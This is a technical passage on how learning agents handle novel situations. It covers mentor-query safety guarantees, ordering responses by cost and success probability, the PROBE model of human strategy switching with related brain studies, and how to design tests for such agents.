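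### Guarantees from asking a mentor

None of these experiments guarantees that an agent will avoid a fatal mistake, and trial and error alone cannot guarantee it. Suppose one door leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever door it chooses may be the bad one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The pay-off μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, provided that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product of these pay-offs. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

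An agent with a 0.1% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average risk is not enough. The goal is for total regret to approach 0 as the number of steps, T, grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches 0.

The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- *The mentor's behaviour is learnable.* The agent knows a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this class is simple enough for standard learning methods.
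- *Advice carries over to similar situations.* If the agent uses advice from state s′ in state s, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the right advice would give by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. The paper calls this *local generalization*.
- *The agent can measure similarity.* It does not need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a new state is from those where it has asked.

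The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for familiarity. At each step:

1. The learner predicts what the mentor would do. It occasionally asks anyway, at random, to improve its predictions.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks, follows the mentor's advice and stores it.
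4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.

Suppose the learner proposes "turn the handle" and the nearest state where the mentor turned a handle is 0.2 away. If L is 0.1, a wrong prediction adds at most two percentage points of risk. The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits the risk each one adds. The product of these two limits approaches 0 if the designer chooses the threshold correctly for the length of the run.

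Plaut and colleagues also prove that local generalization alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, then in the worst case any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and in each section either of two actions could be the safe one. Advice about one section doesn't help in the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

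A robot can avoid catastrophe by never moving, if standing still is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Some earlier definitions compare the two only from the state the agent has reached, so an agent that walked through the bad door would count as successful once every remaining action was equally bad. Under the stricter comparison, the agent's average shortfall per step still approaches 0, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

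### How often the agent has to ask

The guarantee may take an impractically long time to become useful. In the 2025 result on avoiding catastrophe, the limit on the share of steps with a request shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is how many numbers describe a state. The table evaluates this expression with all constant factors set to 1, so it shows the trend and does not predict a particular system's behaviour.

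| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a request in a run of a million steps | Length of run for the share to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |

Similar states become scarcer as the descriptions of states get longer. If each description contains n numbers, halving the distance at which the agent trusts old advice can require 2ⁿ times as many stored examples, which is 1,024 times as many when n is 10. The limit on the extra risk shrinks at about the same slow rate. These are worst-case limits, and an agent that spends most of its time in a few kinds of situation could ask for help much less often.

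The similarity measure is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar states is difficult, though they expect it to be easier than building a complete description of the world in which similar states are close together. In their X-ray example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure has to place them far apart. For the corridor robot, an open door and a closed one may differ by a few pixels but require different actions. Existing detectors miss many such differences, including the misplaced coin.

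The theory requires the mentor to follow one fixed policy that depends only on the state the agent observes, and this assumption is also hard to check. A person may give different advice on different days, or act on information that the robot's sensors do not record.

### Delay, mistaken experts and overload

In the theory, YRC-Bench and HULA, help arrives before the agent has to act, but real help takes time. A car moving at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds a person takes to understand the scene. The corridor robot can stand still at the door while it waits, but a robot in mid-jump has no way to stop. The agent therefore needs a safe way to pause, and it must ask for help while pausing is still possible. This is a practical problem for HULA, which tends to give its highest score to the last step before a danger.

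The expert can also be wrong. Singi and colleagues assume that following the expert always leads to good results, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may not reproduce human variability and biases. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe at each step, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is about 37%, and an agent that performs exactly as well as the mentor has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

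Novel situations may be hard for the expert too. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a failure and 2 for a request, and the agent fails 10% of the time when it acts alone. Asking an expert who fails 4% of the time lowers the expected penalty from 10 to 6, but if the situation is so unfamiliar that the expert fails 9% of the time, asking raises it to 11. An agent that stores advice can also repeat the expert's mistake in every similar state it meets later.

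Frequent requests make the delays longer. Suppose each robot in a fleet asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, and one person handles all the requests, taking two minutes on average for each. The person is busy 40% of the time with 20 robots and 80% of the time with 40. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at about 1.3 minutes for 20 robots and 8 minutes for 40. YRC-Bench applies a fixed penalty per step of help, so its scores do not include this effect.

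The workload falls over time only if the agents learn from the answers. The agent in the theory stores each piece of advice and can reuse it, but HULA and the YRC novices do not learn from the expert during deployment, so they may ask the same question whenever the situation recurs. Even a fleet that learns can overwhelm its supervisor if something new, such as the first snowfall of the winter, makes every robot ask for help within a few minutes.

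## Choosing between the responses and testing the choice

No single response to a gap in an agent's skills is best in every case, because the responses differ in how many resources they use, how likely they are to work and how much damage they can do.

### What the choice depends on

The kind of novelty largely determines which responses can work. If only the goal has changed, generalized policy improvement (GPI) may be enough, but if a door is closed, the agent usually needs a new movement.

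The agent can safely experiment only if it can undo the effects of its actions. Learning a new skill is more worthwhile if the agent will use it often, for example on a hundred doors rather than one. The time each step takes also matters, since a robot may need several seconds for a step that a simulator computes almost instantly. Access to a simulator or an expert changes the choice by making some responses much safer or less time-consuming.

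| Situation | Response to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New goal in a familiar world | Combine skills | The agent's stored predictions are out of date |
| Changed dynamics similar to something it has practised | Switch between whole skills | No skill suits the change |
| New layout of a familiar kind | Explore with a trained policy, as ExpGen does | The skills agree on a wrong action, so exploration never starts |
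| New object, many future encounters, simulator available | Train a new skill for the step that failed | The simulator doesn't include the object |
| New object, few future encounters | Ask a pretrained model for a plan | The plan is plausible but wrong |
| Permanent mistakes, expert within reach | Stop and ask | Help comes too late or is mistaken |
| Permanent mistakes, no expert | Return to familiar states | The goal is somewhere unfamiliar |

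These rules of thumb come from separate experiments. The experiments used different worlds and measured resource use differently, so they don't show how the responses would rank within one system.

### Which response to try first

An invented example shows how cost and probability interact. A robot at a closed door has three possible responses:

| Response | Cost in steps | Chance of success | Cost ÷ chance |
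|---|---|---|---|
| Combine skills | 20 | 0.3 | 67 |
| Explore | 100 | 0.6 | 167 |
| Call a general learner | 400 | 0.95 | 421 |

Assume that each attempt uses its full cost, that a failed attempt does no harm, and that one failure says nothing about the next attempt. If the robot combines skills first, then explores, then calls the learner, it always pays 20 steps. It pays for exploring only if combining fails, and for the learner only if both fail. The average cost is

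20 + 0.7 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 400 = 202 steps

Exploring first and then combining skills raises the average to 220 steps. Starting with the learner raises it to about 405, even if the robot then tries the other two in the better order. The robot fails at all three responses in 1.4% of cases whatever the order, so the order affects only the average number of steps.

The best order ranks attempts by steps divided by probability of success, lowest first. If two neighbouring attempts, A and B, take c_A and c_B steps and succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B, then trying A first takes c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B steps on average, and trying B first takes c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. The first total is smaller exactly when c_A/p_A is smaller than c_B/p_B. Any order that breaks this rule therefore contains a neighbouring pair that the robot could swap to save steps.

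The robot needs only rough estimates of each option's chance of success to put the options in the right order. Combining skills stays first as long as its chance is above 0.12, and exploring stays ahead of the learner as long as its chance is above 0.24. But the estimates should be specific to the kind of novelty the robot faces, because a robot that has handled many changes of goal by combining skills has learned little about whether combining them will work on a door.

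The failure of one response can also make another more likely to fail. Suppose exploring would solve every case that combining skills solves. Exploring then works only 43% of the time after combining has failed, and the best order takes an average of 250 steps instead of 202. Skipping the attempt to combine skills would take an average of 260 steps, so the attempt now saves 10 steps instead of 58.

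The rule minimises the average number of steps, which is the wrong aim if the robot has a deadline. With a limit of 400 steps, the robot has a 72% chance of success if it combines skills and explores, compared with 95% if it goes straight to the learner.

Access to an expert or a simulator can change the best order. If asking an expert counts as 100 steps and gives the right answer 90% of the time, the ratio is 111. The robot should ask after trying to combine skills but before exploring, which lowers the average to 108 steps. If the learner can instead practise in a simulator, reducing its step count to a tenth of the original, its ratio falls to 42. The robot should then try the learner first, for an average of about 45 steps.

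### When the robot will meet the door again

Suppose the general learner produces a skill that opens later doors in 10 steps, while the other responses produce no lasting skill. The robot tries the responses in the same order at every door until it has this skill. If it starts with the response that takes the fewest steps, it still reaches the learner in 28% of encounters and acquires the skill in about 27% of them.

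| Number of doors | Total steps, cheapest response first | Total steps, learner first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 405 |
| 2 | 353 | 434 |
| 3 | 466 | 445 |
| 10 | 789 | 515 |

Calling the learner first is better if the robot will meet at least three doors. If the robot doesn't know how many doors it will meet, calling the learner first is better when the chance of meeting another door after each one is above about 72%.

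This advantage disappears if the robot can store any solution it finds, as Voyager and many other systems can. Every order is equally likely to produce a solution, so later doors take the same effort whichever order the robot used, and the order that takes the least effort is best for any number of doors. The case for using a slow learner is therefore strongest when the quick solutions are too specific or unreliable to reuse.

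### When exploring can do permanent damage

Suppose each exploratory step has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible failure, such as a fall down the stairs. The robot has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, chance of getting through 100 steps without one, so the total risk is 9.5%. To keep the total risk below 1%, each step's risk would have to be below about 0.01%.

A robot that tries the least demanding response first explores in 70% of encounters, so its risk of wrecking itself is 6.7% per door. If it stored nothing, it would have about a 50% chance of wrecking itself over ten doors.

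To decide whether this risk is acceptable, the designer has to judge how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid losing the robot. Calling the learner before exploring takes about 100 more steps on average and lowers the risk by 6.3 percentage points, so exploring first is worthwhile only if losing the robot is no worse than spending about 1,600 steps. For most physical robots, losing the robot would be far worse than that.

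This comparison assumes that the learner practises safely in a simulator. If it practises on the real robot with the same risk per step, its 400 steps carry a 33% chance of irreversible failure, so a slower method that is more likely to work can be the most dangerous choice.

### A procedure that fits human behaviour

People also have to decide when to keep a strategy, return to an old one or invent a new one. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, proposed a complete procedure for this decision, the PROBE model, and tested it on people. Each strategy in the model contains what a person has learned about which response to make to each stimulus, what outcome to expect, and which surrounding cues suggest that the strategy will work.

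The model monitors only a few strategies at a time, although long-term memory can hold many more. On each trial, it works as follows:

1. It estimates the reliability of each monitored strategy, meaning the probability that the strategy matches the present state of the world. It also estimates the probability that none of them does.
2. If one strategy has a reliability above 0.5, the model uses it. No two strategies can pass this threshold at once.
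3. If no strategy passes, the model creates a new one from a mixture of all the strategies in long-term memory. Strategies that suit the present cues count for more, and the mixture includes some random noise.
4. The new strategy controls behaviour and learns from the results. Its initial reliability is normally no more than one third, so it is on trial.
5. If the new strategy passes 0.5 before the others, the model keeps it. If an older strategy passes first, the model returns to that strategy and drops the new one.

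When the model keeps a new strategy but has no room to monitor it, it stops monitoring the least recently used strategy, which remains in long-term memory.

For example, suppose the model monitors strategies A, B and C, with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, and assigns a probability of 0.05 to none of them being right. It chooses the response that A recommends, which A predicts has a 90% chance of success, and the response fails. B and C both predicted a 90% chance of failure for that response. The estimate for "none of them" treats success and failure as equally likely.

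| | Before | Probability it gave to failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| None of them | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The model gets the last column by multiplying the two numbers in each row and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This leaves out a small adjustment for the chance that the world changes between trials. B is now the most reliable strategy, but its reliability is below 0.5, so the model creates a new strategy. If the model monitored only A and B and assigned no probability to both being wrong, A's failure would count directly as evidence for B, and the model could switch to B.

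In *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (2014), Koechlin explains why the model takes these shortcuts. The statistically best method would have to monitor every strategy ever learned and reconsider all its past decisions whenever new information arrived, which would soon require an unmanageable amount of computation.

PROBE detects a mismatch, switches between strategies, combines old ones and learns a new one, which covers most of the responses available to an artificial agent. But it doesn't weigh the drawbacks of each response or account for mistakes that can't be undone. A robot using it would still need a rule for deciding when a trial is too dangerous.

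### Testing the model on people

In the first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four buttons. The right button for each digit earned a reward 90% of the time, and the other buttons 10% of the time. Every 36 to 54 trials, the right buttons for all three digits changed without warning. Each change brought a new set of digit-button pairings in one session, while the same three sets kept returning in the other.

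Just after a change, people pressed the correct button on only about 2% of trials because they were still following the old pairings. About 30 trials later, they chose correctly on about 90% of trials. They improved faster when the same sets of pairings kept returning, though nobody had told them this would happen. Early in a returning set, a success with one digit made a correct response to a different digit more likely, which suggests that people were retrieving whole sets.

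A second experiment, with 49 other people, added colours that indicated which set applied. When Collins and Koechlin later paired familiar sets with new colours, the participants adapted about as quickly as with the old colours, and faster than they learned new sets. The participants had therefore not simply memorised a response to each combination of digit and colour.

Collins and Koechlin compared PROBE with models that lacked more and more of its parts:

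- *MAX* creates a new strategy only when random behaviour seems more reliable than every existing strategy, and it keeps the new strategy without a trial period.
- *FORGET* has a fixed number of strategies. Unused ones gradually fade and become available for new learning.
- *Basic reinforcement learning* has one strategy and keeps adjusting it.

PROBE fitted people's choices best in both experiments on every measure of fit, including one that penalised extra parameters. The best-fitting versions of MAX and FORGET could not use recent outcomes to identify an old set, so they did not reproduce the faster improvement when sets returned. When these models monitored three strategies, they reproduced a difference between the sessions, but mostly because they kept using old responses for too long when the sets were new.

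On average, the best-fitting PROBE model monitored just over three strategies. In another experiment, 30 people faced four returning sets instead of three and improved no faster than people who faced new sets each time. This supports a limit of about three established strategies, or four including one on trial.

The model's new strategies were mostly noise. The fitted noise in the mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.72 in the first experiment and 0.84 in the second. So unless a cue pointed to a stored strategy, the model created a new one largely by pressing buttons at random and learning from the results.

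About a third of the people could not recall the three returning sets afterwards. In the second experiment, these people adapted more slowly than the others to familiar sets but faster to new ones. In the model, this difference comes from a stronger tendency to stick with a newly created strategy, which helps in new situations but wastes earlier learning in familiar ones.

Bouchacourt, Palminteri and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal chunking as a mechanism for unsupervised learning of task-sets*, reanalysed the first experiment and found that retrieval was far from perfect. In the last third of each session, they measured how often people, after their first correct response with a new set, were right the first time they saw each of the other digits. On the first of these digits, people were right 53% of the time when sets returned and 39% when they did not. On the last, the figures were 65%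 and 46%.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also showed that a simpler mechanism can produce this behaviour. Their network strengthens links between pairings that often occur close together, so recalling one pairing brings back the others. These links must form more slowly than the pairings, or the network also links the wrong responses it makes while searching. PROBE's good fit therefore doesn't show that the brain calculates reliability the way the model does.

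An agent may not need elaborate calculations. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, describe work by Findling and colleagues on changing environments. A model that only inferred the present state, with some imprecision, and didn't estimate how often the environment changed came close to the best possible performance and accounted best for human behaviour.

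### Directed and random exploration in the brain

Later studies looked at the *frontopolar cortex*, the region at the very front of the brain. Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014) combined the PROBE approach with brain imaging in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*. They found two parallel systems, one that evaluated the current strategy and another, which included the frontopolar cortex, that evaluated alternatives. Imaging alone can't show whether the region is necessary for evaluating alternatives.

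Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) tested this more directly in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, using magnetic pulses to inhibit that region. They distinguished *directed exploration*, in which a person chooses an option to learn about it, from *random exploration*, in which variability in a person's choices leads them to try different options.

People played games with two slot machines. Each game began with four instructed plays, followed by either one or six free choices. When the instructed plays were split three to one, a preference for the less familiar machine could indicate directed exploration. When they were split evenly, choosing the machine with the lower average payout could indicate random exploration. The researchers measured how much each tendency increased when people had six choices left instead of one, because information is useful only if it can improve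 later choices.

Compared with pulses to a control site, inhibiting the frontopolar cortex reduced directed exploration in the longer games but had no detectable effect on random exploration. To measure the size of the effect, Zajkowski and colleagues used a model in which the chance of choosing the right-hand machine is

1 / (1 + exp[(ΔR + A × ΔI + B) / σ])

ΔR is how much more the left machine is expected to pay than the right one. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right machine is, and 0 if they are equally familiar. A is a bonus for information, B is a preference for one side, and σ is the amount of randomness. Inhibition lowered A by about 4.8 points in the longer games and left σ roughly unchanged.

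For example, suppose the right-hand machine is less familiar and seems to pay 5 points less, with A = 8, B = 0 and σ = 5. A person chooses it 65% of the time. Lowering A by 4.8 reduces this to 41% without changing the amount of randomness.

The statistical evidence for a selective effect was modest, with a p-value of 0.036 in the main test, but other results are consistent with such an effect. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* tested 82 people on the same kind of game. Their discounting of delayed rewards was related only to directed exploration. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, frontopolar activity on exploratory trials began to differ from activity on other trials about 0.58 seconds into the decision, before the average response at 0.97 seconds.

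Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, applied a weak electric current to the frontopolar cortex during the PROBE task. They expected that inhibiting this region would increase exploration by making old strategies harder to retrieve. The number of exploratory trials did not change reliably among the 42 people analyzed, but blood oxygen measurements showed no effect of the current either, so it may have been too weak to inhibit the region.

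In the same study, Timokhov and colleagues generated artificial choices with known PROBE parameters and then tried to recover those parameters. They recovered the learning rate well, but the estimate of the parameter that controls randomness in choosing actions was sometimes far from its true value. An evaluator who fits a complex model to an agent's behaviour should run the same check before attributing a difference to one parameter.

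Koechlin argued that monitoring alternative strategies depends on a part of the frontopolar cortex that monkeys apparently lack. *Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing* (Ainsworth, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2025) makes this less certain. In the study, two macaques matched pictures by colour or by shape, and the correct rule changed without warning. Frontopolar activity tracked the value of the rule that was not in force. Electrical stimulation on a single trial made the monkeys test that rule less often on the following trials and slowed their adaptation when the rule changed. But the monkeys had only two familiar rules to choose from, so the experiment doesn't show that they can monitor several strategies or create new ones as people do.

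The distinction between the two kinds of exploration matters for an artificial agent because a designer could damage one without affecting the other. An agent may act unpredictably but never choose an action in order to learn from it. An evaluator could test for this by varying how many choices remain in a version of the slot-machine game.

### Designing a test

A useful test should include whole families of tasks that were absent from training. Testing only new settings of familiar tasks can give a misleading result. MetaBFM almost always succeeded with new goal positions but almost never with new task families. The families should also require different responses. If combining skills solves every test task, an agent that always combines skills will appear to choose well.

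The test should also include familiar tasks, so that the evaluator can count false alarms. Some changes should be harmless, and others should open a better route without making the old one fail. Collins and Koechlin's two sessions suggest another comparison, between a problem that returns and an equally difficult new one. If the agent adapts faster to the returning problem, it is probably reusing what it stored. The evaluator can then change the old problem's appearance to test whether the agent can recognise it without the original cues.

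**Baselines.** Comparing an agent with one that acts at random shows how much of its score requires skill. In the Procgen game Heist, random play completed more unseen levels than trained agents did, which could not be seen from the trained agents' success rate alone. To test how well an agent chooses among its responses, the evaluator can compare it with a version that tries them in random order. The invented robot would need about 299 steps per door in random order, compared with 202 in the best order.

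**Removing one response at a time.** This shows what each response contributes, but only if the evaluator measures cost as well as success. For the invented robot at a single door, the results would be:

| Version | Average steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 202 | 98.6% |
| Without combining skills | 260 | 98.0% |
| Without exploring | 300 | 96.5% |
| Without the general learner | 90 | 72.0% |

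Combining skills barely raises the success rate but saves 58 steps per door, so a test that measures only success would understate its value. Removing one response at a time can also hide the value of two responses that substitute for each other. If exploring and combining skills solve the same cases, the evaluator has to remove both to see how much they contribute together.

**Counting interactions.** The interaction count should include failed attempts, resets and any practice after the agent meets the new problem. Steps in a simulator, steps under an expert's control and computing time need separate totals, because users weigh them differently. It also helps to report success at several step limits, because an agent's ranking against another could depend on the limit. The invented robot with all three responses succeeds 30% of the time within 20 steps, 72% within 120 and 98.6% within 520.

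**Scoring noticing and solving separately.** Two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose each faces 100 new problems:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | 60 | 90 |
| Solved after noticing | 45 | 50 |
| Solved without noticing | 10 | 5 |
| Total solved | 55 | 55 |

Agent A solves 75% of the problems it notices, and Agent B solves 56%. If the problems they missed are about as difficult as the rest, then with a perfect detector A would solve about 75% of all the problems, but B only about 56%. B needs better responses rather than a better detector. The evaluator can check this by telling each agent when a problem is new and running the test again. YRC-Bench used a similar method, replacing parts of its coordination policies to find out which part limited performance.

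Evaluators need to count permanent failures separately, because a few of them can have little effect on an average score. Testing for these failures also takes much longer. If an agent takes n independent steps without a permanent failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per step is below about 3/n. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 steps without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Those steps must include the kinds of novelty the agent will face, because an agent with a long safe record in familiar corridors may still fail on its first staircase.
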